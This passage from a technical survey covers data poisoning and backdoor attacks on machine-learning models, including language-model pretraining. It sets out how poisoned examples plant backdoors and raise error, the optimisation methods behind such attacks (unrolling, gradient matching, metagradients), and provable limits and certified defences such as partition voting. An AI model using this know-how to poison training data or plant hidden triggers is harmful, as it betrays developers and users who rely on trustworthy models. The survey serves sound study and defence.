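The dataset size $n$ appears only multiplied by $\nu$. If the clean data never vary along the trigger, $n$ drops out, and only the number of poisoned examples matters. For example, with $\alpha=1$ and $\Lambda=10$, 90 poisoned examples produce a response of 0.9 in a dataset of any size. If instead $\nu=0.01$, the same 90 produce a response of 0.45 in a dataset of 10,000 examples and less than 0.01 in a dataset of a million. With no penalty and no clean variation along the trigger, a single poisoned example is enough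 to plant the backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves results of this kind for linear models and simple networks.

A string of characters that almost never occurs in ordinary text resembles a direction with no clean variation, so the formula offers one possible reason why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. It also suggests that this pattern might fail for a trigger made of common words, because clean documents containing those words would counteract the poison, and their number grows with the dataset. If the learner averages the errors and keeps the penalty fixed, $\Lambda$ grows with $n$, and the share matters again even for a rare trigger.

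The analogy is limited because a language model in pre-training predicts each token from the ones before it, rather than a separate label. The text supplies its own labels, so an attacker who writes a document controls both the inputs and the targets. One document also contains many predictions, while a poisoned image contributes a single label, so counts of poisoned documents and poisoned images are not directly comparable. The linear theories also assume that the learner reaches the exact minimum of its loss, but a language model stops training after a limited number of steps. In the 110-layer image network, changing the step size alone determined whether a backdoor with 0.1% poison worked.

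## Approximations for neural networks

A neural network passes the features through several layers of weights, with a nonlinear function between layers, so its training loss is not convex in those weights. The exact formulas for linear models do not apply, so an attacker has to approximate how poisoned data affects the trained network.

### What fails without convexity

A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show the difficulty. If it predicts $abx$ and every clean example has $x=1$ and $y=1$, the average squared loss is $(ab-1)^2$.

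- Every pair of weights with $ab=1$ is a minimiser, including $(1,1)$ and $(2,0.5)$.
- At each of these minimisers, the determinant of the Hessian is $4(a^2b^2-1)=0$. The Hessian is singular, so the inverse in the implicit gradient does not exist.
- The gradient is also zero at $(0,0)$, where the network predicts 0 for every input. This is a saddle point. The loss curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another, so the Hessian is indefinite. An attacker who replaced training with the stationarity condition would wrongly treat this model as a possible outcome.

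Networks that make identical predictions can respond differently to poison. A small gradient step on a poisoned point changes the product $ab$ in proportion to $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 at $(a,b)=(1,1)$ and 4.25 at $(2,0.5)$. The same poison therefore changes the predictions about twice as much when training starts at the second point.

The minimiser that a learner approaches depends on the random starting weights, the order of the examples and when training stops. Larger networks that fit the training set equally well can disagree on new inputs. An attack can therefore succeed in one training run and fail in another on the same poisoned dataset.

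Koh and Liang avoided these problems in their attack on dog and fish photographs by retraining only the last layer. Researchers have also applied implicit gradients to whole networks, but the method then loses its guarantee of correctness, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025).

### Differentiating through the training steps

An attacker can replace the minimiser with the weights that training actually produces after $T$ steps. Let $F(\theta,D)$ be the learner's objective on the poisoned data $D$, and let $\rho$ be the step size. Gradient descent repeats

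$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\rho\,\nabla_\theta F(\theta_t,D),\qquad t=0,\dots,T-1 .$$

Every step is an ordinary differentiable calculation, so the chain rule gives the effect of moving a poisoned point $x_c$:

$$\frac{\partial\theta_{t+1}}{\partial x_c}=(I-\rho H_t)\frac{\partial\theta_t}{\partial x_c}-\rho B_t .$$

Here $H_t$ is the Hessian at $\theta_t$, and $B_t$ is the rate at which the training gradient changes as the point moves. The term with $B_t$ is the direct effect of the current step, and the other term carries forward the effects of earlier steps. The calculation does not require a unique minimiser or the inverse of the Hessian. It is exact for a single training run with fixed starting weights, data order and number of steps.

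If $H$ and $B$ stay constant, the steps add up to

$$\frac{\partial\theta_T}{\partial x_c}=-\big[I-(I-\rho H)^T\big]H^{-1}B ,$$

where the superscript $T$ is a power. When training converges, the power shrinks to zero and the implicit gradient remains.

The same formula gives the error from truncation, which is differentiating through only the last few steps of a longer run. For the ten clean points with $x=\pm1$ and $y=x$, plus a poisoned point at $x=3$ whose response the attacker can change, a loss of half the squared error has a curvature of 19. At $\rho=0.01$, the last five steps capture 65% of the full effect on the slope and the last twenty capture 99%. But in a direction with a curvature of 0.19, the last twenty steps capture less than 4%. Truncation therefore misses most of the effect in flat directions, where injected points can move a model farthest.

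Memory use is the other difficulty. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (Mehra and Hamm, 2019) compares the computational requirements of several approximations. The table shows how each requirement grows, where $p$ is the number of network weights and $u$ the number of values the attacker can change.

| Method | Computation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the derivative forward with training | $uT$ | $up$ |
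| Work backwards from the final weights | $T$ | $u+pT$ |
| Solve for the implicit gradient approximately | $T$ | $u+p$ |
| Penalty method | $T$ | $u+p$ |

For a network with 10 million weights, one saved copy takes 40 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Working backwards through 10,000 steps, with a copy saved at each step, would require 400 gigabytes. If the attacker controlled 1,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, carrying the derivative forward would require about 120 terabytes.

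### Unrolled training

Unrolling means differentiating through a limited number of training steps. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) uses it to maximise the loss on a clean validation set after $T$ steps. The attacker knows the network and how it trains, or substitutes a similar learner. To save memory, the method recomputes earlier weights by running training in reverse.

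The reversal is approximate because the algorithm undoes each step using the gradient at the weights after that step, rather than before it. In the example with a curvature of 19, ten steps forward and ten back leave the slope at 69% of its original distance from the minimum.

The attack worked on small models. With 100 training emails and about 15% of the data poisoned, it raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a network with ten hidden neurons to 25%. A larger network for recognising handwritten digits, with more than 450,000 weights, was much harder to poison. Adding ten poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones did not significantly increase its error, while the same number raised the error of a logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks might be more resilient, but they described the test as a proof of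 concept.

Huang and Geiping (2020), in *MetaPoison*, applied unrolling to targeted attacks with faint image changes and correct labels. Their method amounts to averaging the attacker's loss over several networks:

$$\min_{D_p}\ \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};\theta^{(j)}_T\big).$$

Averaging over networks makes the poison less dependent on one set of starting weights. It does not remove the truncation error, because the effect on each network is still computed over only a short stretch of training. Huang and Geiping report success against networks trained from scratch, which earlier clean-label attacks had not achieved.

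### A penalty in place of training

Mehra and Hamm avoid both the inverse and the stored training path. They treat the network's weights as variables and add a penalty whenever the training gradient is not zero:

$$\min_{D_p,\ \theta}\ -A(\theta)+\frac\gamma2\big\lVert\nabla_\theta F(\theta,D_c\cup D_p)\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

As $\gamma$ grows, the solution must come closer to satisfying the learner's stationarity condition. The analysis assumes that the learner has one minimiser and an invertible Hessian, although the method also converged in small artificial problems with a singular Hessian. A zero gradient may also belong to a saddle point or a maximum, so the method adds a term that favours low training loss in the early stages.

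If several models fit the data, the method picks the one that suits the attacker, which a real learner may never reach. Suppose a linear model trains on one example at $(1,0)$ with response 1. The weights $(1,-5)$ fit it perfectly and give a target at $(0,1)$ a score of $-5$, so the attack would appear to succeed without any poison. A learner that starts from zero weights would reach the weights $(1,0)$ and give the target a score of 0. Large networks can usually fit their training data in many ways, so an attacker has to retrain from fresh starting weights to check whether the attack works.

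Mehra and Hamm tested their poison by retraining only the last layer of the network. They added one altered photograph to the dog and fish data and measured how much distortion was needed to change the prediction on a chosen test image. The penalty method needed less distortion than an earlier attack to reach the same success rate. Since the rest of the network stayed fixed, the learner was a softmax regression with a convex loss, so the experiment provides little evidence about attacks on a whole network.

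### Matching features or gradients

The earlier attack in that comparison was feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2018. It replaces the learner's problem with a distance. Let $r(x)$ be the features that a network computes before its last layer. The attacker starts from an ordinary image $x_b$ of the wrong class and looks for a similar image whose features match those of the target:

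$$\min_{x_c}\ \lVert r(x_c)-r(x_t)\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x_c-x_b\rVert_2\le\epsilon .$$

This works because a linear last layer with weights $w$ cannot give very different scores to nearly identical features. The two scores differ by at most $\lVert w\rVert_2\lVert r(x_c)-r(x_t)\rVert_2$. If the weights have norm 2 and the features are 0.1 apart, the difference is at most 0.2. A learner that gives the poisoned image a margin of 1 must then give the target a margin of at least 0.8 on the same side of the boundary, which is the wrong side for the target.

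The attack assumes that the victim keeps the feature extractor fixed and that the last layer fits the poisoned image. If the victim retrains the whole network, the features change, and the poisoned image and the target may no longer have similar features. If the clean examples outweigh the poisoned image, the learner may misclassify the poisoned image without changing the target's classification.

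Gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in *Witches' Brew* in 2021, is meant for networks that the victim trains from scratch. The attacker trains a clean network with weights $\theta$ and makes bounded changes $\delta_i$ to some training images. The goal is for their combined gradient to point in the same direction as the gradient that would teach the network the wrong label for the target:

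$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\Big(\sum_i\nabla_\theta\ell(x_i+\delta_i,y_i;\theta),\ \nabla_\theta\ell(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};\theta)\Big).$$

If $g_p$ and $g_t$ are these two gradients, a small training step on the poisoned images changes the target's loss under the wrong label by about

$$-\rho\,\lVert g_p\rVert_2\lVert g_t\rVert_2\cos(g_p,g_t).$$

Any angle below 90 degrees therefore helps the attacker. Gradient matching requires much less computation than unrolling because it holds $\theta$ fixed, but it describes only steps taken near that clean network. The angle can widen as the victim's weights move, and gradients from clean images can cancel the poison's effect. Unlike the KKT attack on linear models, gradient matching does not specify a model at which training should stop.

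### How often a single prediction changes

Gradient matching nevertheless often succeeds when the attacker knows the victim's network and training procedure. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it on 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10. For each image they tried all nine wrong labels, altering 1% of the training set and retraining an 18-layer network from eight random starts. The network gave the image the chosen wrong label in 79% of runs.

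Success rates varied widely around that average. Attacks succeeded in all eight runs for 59% of the 900 combinations of image and label, but in fewer than 40% of runs for 17% of the combinations. Images that clean networks classified correctly throughout training were harder to attack. For some wrong labels, the average success rate on these images was 47%, compared with 94% for images that clean networks often misclassified.

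Xu and colleagues also propose a measure of difficulty that takes little computation and doesn't require running an attack. They take one gradient step on the target itself, towards the wrong label, and record the smallest step size that changes the prediction. A large value suggests a difficult target. The measure depends on the wrong label as well as the image, which matters because some labels are much easier to induce than others. However, because the step changes the weights directly, the measure doesn't account for whether any permitted training image could cause the same change.

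### Raising the overall error

Changing one correct prediction to a wrong one adds only 0.01 percentage points to the error on a test set of 10,000 images. An indiscriminate attack therefore has to change many predictions, while training on the clean images still favors the correct ones.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* treats poisoning as a game in which the attacker and learner alternate updates. The attacker uses second-order information about the learner's response at its current weights, without waiting for training to finish. A separate network generates the poison, so the attacker can optimise tens of thousands of points together. The attacker needs the training data and the victim's training procedure, but not the test set. The approximation of the learner's response is least reliable when the weights are far from a minimum or the Hessian is singular.

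Lu, Kamath and Yu followed this with Gradient Canceling in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). The KKT attack requires gradients to cancel at a target model, and Gradient Canceling extends this condition to neural networks. Without convexity, however, meeting the condition does not guarantee that training will end at that model.

When Engstrom and colleagues tested Gradient Canceling on CIFAR-10 with 2.5% of the training data poisoned, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They attribute the larger drops in the original paper to poisoned images with pixel values outside the valid range. As with linear models, a larger feasible set can make an attack look much stronger.

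Their own attack did far more damage under the same limits. They call a gradient through the whole training run a metagradient, and their algorithm, REPLAY, computes it exactly without storing every state. REPLAY saves a few states and reruns the training between them when it needs the others. With a branching factor $k$, memory grows as $k\log_kT$, and the algorithm runs training $1+\log_kT$ times. For $T=10{,}000$ steps and $k=10$, REPLAY saves about 40 states instead of 10,000 but runs training five times. Differentiating through each step requires further computation.

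An exact metagradient can still be useless. Engstrom and colleagues often obtained infinite values for ordinary networks. One possible cause is repeated multiplication by the factors $I-\rho H_t$, which can exceed 1 in directions of negative curvature. The product of 1,000 factors of 1.1, for example, is too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent. Even a finite metagradient is a poor guide if it changes sharply when the data change slightly.

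They therefore altered the network to make it respond more smoothly to the data. They replaced maximum pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, with averaging. They moved the normalisation layers and scaled down the final output. The attacker controlled 1,000 of the 40,000 training images and could choose any valid pixel values and labels. At every step of the attack, they trained a new network from random weights in a new data order, so the poison could not depend on one particular set of starting weights or one data order.

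Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The rise in error was nearly six times the poisoned share, well above Suya and colleagues' threshold for an effective attack. The failures of earlier attacks were therefore due more to weak optimisation than to any natural immunity of deep networks. The experiment used one dataset and a short training run of 12 passes, and the poison only had to consist of valid images and labels. It does not show how much damage would remain after sanitisation.

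### When every training image changes

Another line of work makes small changes to almost every training image. The resulting images are called unlearnable examples, because a network trained on them performs badly on clean images. The formulation is

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}L(D_{\text{val}},\hat\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat\theta\in\arg\min_\theta\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(x_i+\delta_i,y_i;\theta),\quad\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le r .$$

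The limit $r$ applies to every pixel. Unlike in attacks that inject points, the learner's objective here contains no clean data, which greatly increases the attacker's power.

A linear example shows why. Suppose two equally common classes have 1,000 features and means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with $\lVert\mu\rVert_2=2$. Within each class, the variance is 1 in every direction perpendicular to a unit vector $v$ and 0.01 along $v$, which is itself perpendicular to $\mu$. The attacker shifts a fraction $\eta$ of each class by $yv$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label, so the shifted examples from the two classes move in opposite directions. The shift has length 1, which is small compared with the typical distance of about 32 between an example and its class mean.

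With normal classes, ample data and squared loss, the fitted weights are proportional to

$$\mu+\frac{\eta}{0.01+\eta(1-\eta)}\,v .$$

The table gives the resulting error on clean test data.

| Share of examples shifted | Weight on $v$ | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.4% |
| 99% | 50 | 22.8% |
| 100% | 100 | 34.8% |

When every example is shifted, $v$ predicts the label almost perfectly, so the learner relies on it and gives the real class difference little relative weight. On clean images, $v$ carries only noise. The learner's error stays close to zero on its training data, and would also be close to zero on validation data with the same shifts. If even 10% of the examples are clean, the learner can learn from them that $v$ is unreliable, and most of the damage disappears.

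Attackers seldom control an entire training set, but data owners control what they publish. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) describes a company that wants to release driving videos for approved researchers while preventing others from training on them. The company perturbs every frame and gives approved users a secret key and software to remove the perturbations. According to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, critics say that unlearnable examples offer "a false sense of security". The linear example supports part of this concern, since someone with a modest number of clean examples could undo most of the protection.

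These results are compatible with the difficulty of raising overall error by injecting a few images, because the attacks differ greatly in how much clean data counteracts the poison. In a targeted attack, few training examples constrain the prediction on one unusual image, and a flexible network can change that prediction without changing most others. An attacker who injects a few images to raise overall error has to overcome many clean examples of every class. When an attacker alters every training image, no clean examples remain to correct the network.

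### Another seed, another network

An attack that depends on the victim's random starting weights is of little practical use. Xu and colleagues and Engstrom and colleagues both tested poison on networks trained from new random starting weights, and their average results show that it can still work when the seed changes. Because both tests used the kind of network the poison was designed for, they do not show that it works on other kinds.

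Engstrom and colleagues tested that question in a limited way by training a standard version of their network, without the changes that made it smoother, on the same poisoned data. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so about 10 of the 14 points of damage remained. The two networks were closely related, so the result may not extend to a very different design.

Older evidence on transfer is mixed. Muñoz-González and colleagues found that poison made for one linear classifier worked almost as well on another and had a noticeable effect on a small neural network. Poison made for the small network did much less harm to the linear classifiers. On handwritten digits, poison made for logistic regression had no effect on a larger network, and poison made for that network harmed logistic regression no more than random label flips did.

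Huang and Geiping reported much better transfer. Their poison worked against several networks with unknown training settings and against Google's commercial AutoML service, whose model was undisclosed. But Xu and colleagues, citing the benchmark *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, report that success drops severely when the attacker has to use a surrogate network. Transfer is evidently possible, but a success rate measured with full knowledge of the victim is a poor estimate of what an attacker without that knowledge could achieve.

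### Removing the effect after training

A defender who finds poisoned data after training can delete it and retrain, but retraining a large network takes a lot of computation. Machine unlearning alters the existing weights instead. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as a model equivalent to one trained from scratch without the deleted data.

Approximate unlearning is unreliable even when the defender has identified all the poison. *MUBox* (2025) compared several methods on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network after label-flip and backdoor attacks. The methods' success varied with the type of attack and its settings. One method, PGU, could not preserve test accuracy when the number of flipped labels to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

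Defenders usually find only part of the poison, and then even complete retraining can fail. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*, citing earlier work, that the new model can learn the backdoor from the remaining poisoned examples. In Granziol and Flynn's 110-layer network, a backdoor planted with a tenth of the poison was almost as reliable as one planted with the full amount. A defender who found nine out of ten poisoned images and retrained without them could therefore expect the backdoor to keep working on most triggered inputs.

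Schoepf and Foster try to remove the trigger from the trained weights using only the poisoned examples that the defender has found. Unlearning can damage useful parts of the network, but their method reduced accuracy by only 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method, SSD. Unlike retraining on the remaining data, their method does not require the defender to find every poisoned example, but the known examples must share a trigger with the hidden ones.

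## Limits that hold against every attack

Attacks keep improving, as Engstrom and colleagues showed for neural networks, so only a proof can rule out a more damaging one. Some proofs, such as the minimax certificate and the bound for linear learners, limit the average error over all inputs. Others protect the prediction on one chosen input, for example by giving the minimum number of label changes needed to alter it. The difference matters to a defender because a model with a low test error can still misclassify the one input that the attacker cares about.

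### Two problems that produce the same data

Theorists usually study the limits on average error under malicious noise, a model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. Each training example is clean with probability $1-\eta$; otherwise, the attacker chooses both its features and its label. The attacker knows the true labelling rule, the input distribution and the state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power.

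Suppose that two rules agree on every input except $x^*$, which occurs with probability $r$. Rule A gives $x^*$ the label $+1$ and rule B gives it the label $-1$. If A is true, clean copies of $x^*$ with the label $+1$ make up a share $(1-\eta)r$ of the training data. The attacker uses the whole budget on copies of $x^*$ with the label $-1$, which make up a share $\eta$. If B is true, the attacker does the reverse. The training data then have the same distribution under both rules when

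$$\eta=(1-\eta)\,r,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \eta=\frac{r}{1+r}.$$

No amount of data or computation can now reveal which rule is true. Whichever label the learner picks for $x^*$ is wrong under one of the rules, and the test error under that rule is $r$. Since $\eta=\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, the two shares match when $r=\varepsilon$. So on some problems, a learner cannot guarantee an error below the poisoned fraction $\varepsilon$. An attacker with a larger budget can achieve the same result by using the surplus to supply correct examples.

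Kearns and Li published this bound in 1993 in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Their proof is slightly more elaborate because their learner requests positive and negative examples separately. It uses two rules and four inputs, one for each combination of labels that the rules can give. The bound applies to any set of candidate rules that contains such a pair, as all the sets they study do. As they put it, a learner who wants 90% accuracy can tolerate at most about 10% corruption.

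Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents the argument as a standard way to prove that learning is impossible. He contrasts it with random label flips, which a learner can overcome by minimising mistakes, given enough data. In the argument, both rules make equally many mistakes however much data the learner collects.

The bound is also tight for learners that give each input a fixed label. If a learner could minimise the number of mistakes directly, poisoning would raise its error on the clean training data by at most $\varepsilon$ (see the first section). With enough data, the same holds approximately for new inputs.

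The amount of data needed grows quickly near the limit. Suppose the learner wants an error of at most $a$, and $\eta$ is $\Delta$ below the limit $a/(1+a)$. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the learner needs on the order of $a/\Delta^2+d_{\text{VC}}/\Delta$ examples, where the VC dimension $d_{\text{VC}}$ measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the first term and doubles the second.

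### Tossing a coin at the disputed input

A learner that labels $x^*$ by tossing a fair coin each time has an error of $r/2$ under both rules, which is half the bound. Kearns and Li state that their results also cover randomised predictions, but this example shows that the bound does not. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the limit on the noise rate as $2a/(1+2a)$ for a desired error $a$, which is equivalent to a minimum error of $\varepsilon/2$.

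In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no learner can achieve an error below $\varepsilon/2$, but with a practical number of examples they got only as low as $\tfrac67\varepsilon$. Whether a learner could reach $\varepsilon/2$ with that much data remained open until Blanc (2026) presented one that does in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*. Because the clean examples are not marked, the learner computes prediction probabilities that work well on every subset of $(1-\eta)n$ examples that some candidate rule fits perfectly, since the clean examples must form one such subset. The method is efficient only if the learner has a fast way to find the rule with the fewest mistakes, and this problem is intractable in general for linear classifiers.

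The limits are higher when the attacker can see the clean examples and choose which ones to corrupt. Suppose $x^*$ has probability $2\eta$ and the attacker changes the labels of half its copies. Both labels are then equally common at $x^*$, so any fixed prediction there has an error of $2\eta$ under one of the rules. The table gives the lowest average error a learner can guarantee on every problem, according to results that Blanc proves or cites.

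| What the attacker does to a share $\eta$ of the data | Fixed predictions | Randomised predictions | Both at $\eta=10\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies arbitrary examples, without choosing which clean ones are lost | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | $\tfrac12\eta/(1-\eta)$ | 11.1%, 5.6% |
| Changes the labels of chosen examples | $2\eta$ | $\eta$ | 20%, 10% |
| Replaces chosen examples entirely | $2\eta$ | $\tfrac32\eta$ | 20%, 15% |

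A learner who knows the distribution of clean inputs can reduce the last figure to $\eta$. Blanc also shows that fixed predictions can do nearly as well as randomised ones if no single input has a substantial probability. The higher limits therefore matter mainly for data in which identical inputs keep recurring. The lower limits are more relevant to photographs, which seldom repeat exactly.

### Why real results fall on both sides of the bound

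The Kearns–Li argument proves that every learner fails on at least one of two problems, but a real dataset may resemble the problem on which the learner succeeds. With the normal classes at ±2, for example, an attack budget of 5% added only 0.2 percentage points of error unless the attacker could reverse the boundary. Few clean inputs lie near that boundary, whereas in the two-point example a share $\varepsilon$ of future inputs falls exactly where the attacker has made the labels ambiguous.

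The bound describes what the best learner can guarantee. A learner that takes no precautions can do much worse, because a few distant points can dominate its surrogate loss. The error of the linear SVM on the Enron data rose by about seven times the poisoned fraction.

### Huber's contamination model

Statisticians had studied a similar problem since 1964, when Peter Huber proposed a model in which the observed data follow the mixture

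$$(1-\eta)P+\eta Q .$$

Here $P$ is the clean distribution and $Q$ can be any distribution. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) describes malicious noise in the same form, applied to labelled examples. In Huber's model the attacker fixes $Q$ in advance, whereas under malicious noise the attacker can adapt to the examples already drawn.

The two-point argument also applies here. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. An attacker can make two clean distributions produce the same mixture if and only if this distance is at most $\eta/(1-\eta)$, which is $\varepsilon$. The distributions of labelled examples under rules A and B are at a distance of $r$.

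The same condition limits how well anyone can estimate an average. Two normal distributions with variance 1 are at a total variation distance of 5% when their means are 0.125 apart, so with $\varepsilon=5\%$ no estimator can guarantee an error below half that gap, or 0.063. The sample median achieves this figure with ample data. If the attacker moves all the poison to infinity, the median moves only to the point with 52.5% of the clean data below it, which is 0.063 from the true mean. A single distant point, however, can move the sample mean any distance.

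### Efficient estimators and what they assume

The median works less well with many features. An attacker who gives the poisoned points extreme values in every feature shifts each feature's median by 0.063. With 784 uncorrelated features, these shifts add up to a distance of $0.063\sqrt{784}$, or about 1.8. Estimators whose error did not grow with the number of features existed before 2016, but no one knew how to compute them in reasonable time. That year, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues found efficient methods, as did Lai, Rao and Vempala independently.

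The methods exploit the fact that poison cannot move the mean far without raising the variance. Suppose that the clean data have variance 1 in every direction and that the poisoned points lie, on average, at a distance $t$ from the clean mean. The observed mean moves by $\eta t$. Along the line between the two means, the observed variance is at least

$$(1-\eta)+\eta(1-\eta)\,t^2 .$$

The learner can therefore look for the direction with the largest variance, remove points that lie far out along it, and repeat until no direction has a variance above some level $V$. Leaving aside the clean examples that this removes, which the published proofs account for, the remaining shift is at most

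$$\eta t\le\sqrt{\varepsilon\,(V-1+\eta)} .$$

With $\varepsilon=5\%$ and $V=1.1$, the limit is 0.09, whatever the number of features.

This calculation assumes that the learner knows the variance of the clean data. If the learner knows only that it is at most 1 in every direction, the poison can go undetected in a direction where the clean data hardly vary. The limit is then $\sqrt{\varepsilon V}$, or 0.22 for $\varepsilon=5\%$ and $V=1$. The learner also needs many more examples than features, because otherwise chance alone produces directions with a large variance.

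*Sever*, a 2019 algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, applies this idea to supervised learning. Poisoned points influence a fitted model through their loss gradients, so the algorithm trains a model and looks for a direction in which the gradients of all the examples have unusually high variance. It then removes the examples whose gradients are most extreme in that direction and trains again. Its guarantee requires the gradients of clean examples to have limited variance in every direction.

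Other methods assume more about the features. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) cites two that provably learn linear classifiers from poisoned data when the clean features follow an isotropic log-concave distribution. Such a distribution, for example the standard normal, has the same variance in every direction and no heavy tails. Word counts do not fit this assumption, since most of them are zero.

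These results explain why a robust learner can be both accurate and fast despite the worst-case bounds. However, the learner usually cannot verify the assumptions, because it sees the clean data only after the attacker has added to them. The guarantees also concern average error or the distance between fitted parameters, so an attacker may change one prediction without violating them.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

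Protecting individual predictions requires a different kind of guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain one by limiting how many models a poisoned point can reach:

1. Split the training set into $k$ parts that do not overlap.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let the models vote on each new input, and predict the label with the most votes.

An inserted point enters only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. This holds even if the attacker fully controls that model, so the method works with neural networks and does not require a convex loss or any assumption about the clean distribution.

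Suppose that 250 models give 160 votes to the correct label and 90 to another. Each inserted point can at best move one vote from the first label to the second, which narrows the gap by two. After 34 insertions the count is 126 to 124, and after 35 it is 125 to 125. If ties go to the correct label, the prediction withstands 35 insertions, and otherwise 34. In general, if the leading label has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the prediction withstands

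$$\left\lfloor\frac{v_1-v_2-\text{tie}}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where "tie" is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With more than two labels, the learner uses the rival that gives the lowest figure. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, and may affect two parts, so 35 insertions correspond to only 17 alterations.

The proof depends on how the learner assigns examples to parts. Levine and Feizi compute each example's part from the sum of its pixel values, so an inserted example changes only one part. If the learner instead put every 250th example in the same part, one insertion would shift all the later examples and could change every model. Levine and Feizi also sort each part before training and fix the random seed, so that the same examples always produce the same model.

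The table gives their main results. Median size is the largest number of insertions and deletions for which the method guarantees a correct prediction on half the test images.

| Training images | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
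| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more parts raises the largest possible certificate, $k/2$, but gives each model less data to learn from. On MNIST, 20 images are enough for a model to be right about half the time, and the errors of 3,000 such models largely cancel. On CIFAR-10, the models become so inaccurate that the gap in votes shrinks faster than the number of votes grows. With 1,000 parts, the vote is right less than half the time even without an attack, so there is no median size.

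Each certified prediction withstands every attack of the stated size, so the certificates all hold at once and also guarantee an average accuracy. On MNIST with 3,000 parts, no attack with 509 insertions can push the accuracy below 50%. This is a weak guarantee on average error, because the budget is only $\varepsilon=0.85\%$ and a learner who could minimise mistakes would lose at most 0.85 percentage points on its clean training data. Adding up certificates for single predictions is pessimistic because it lets the attacker choose a new set of poisoned points for every test image, while a real attacker has to use the same set for all of them.

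Much larger guarantees are possible if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn features from all the images without their labels, and the learner splits only the labels into parts. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and for half the test images, changing any 392 labels could not alter the prediction. This is far more than the nine insertions or deletions in the general case, but it holds only if the attacker has not tampered with the images.

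*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each example to train several models, in a pattern designed to improve the guarantee.

### The cost on a harder task

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They used narrower networks for the smaller parts, which kept the total training time below that of a single model. The accuracy still fell sharply:

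| Parts | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 52.5% | 35.9% | 32.1% | 26.0% | 23.6% | 18.3% |

With 16 parts, even a unanimous vote withstands at most eight insertions. The learner would therefore lose 34 percentage points of accuracy in exchange for a guarantee against at most eight inserted images among more than a million. The loss was smaller when the correct class only had to be among the model's top 100 guesses, with accuracy falling from 97.0% to 83.2%.

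In practice, voting can stop attacks far larger than the certificate covers, but unlike the certificate, this extra protection depends on the attack. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor with a single black pixel as the trigger in 1,281 images, or 0.1% of the training set. It succeeded 67.4% of the time against one model and 0.35% of the time against a vote of 16 models. Splitting the data leaves the poisoned share in each part roughly unchanged but reduces the number of poisoned images in each to about 80, apparently too few for a model to learn such a faint trigger. Voting gave almost no protection against a 16 × 16 pixel trigger planted in the same number of images, which succeeded 99.0% of the time against the vote and 99.5% against one model.

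### Exact certificates from a solver

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) certify an ordinary training run rather than the special kind of learner that partition aggregation covers. They write the attack, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem, whose global maximum corresponds to the worst possible attack.

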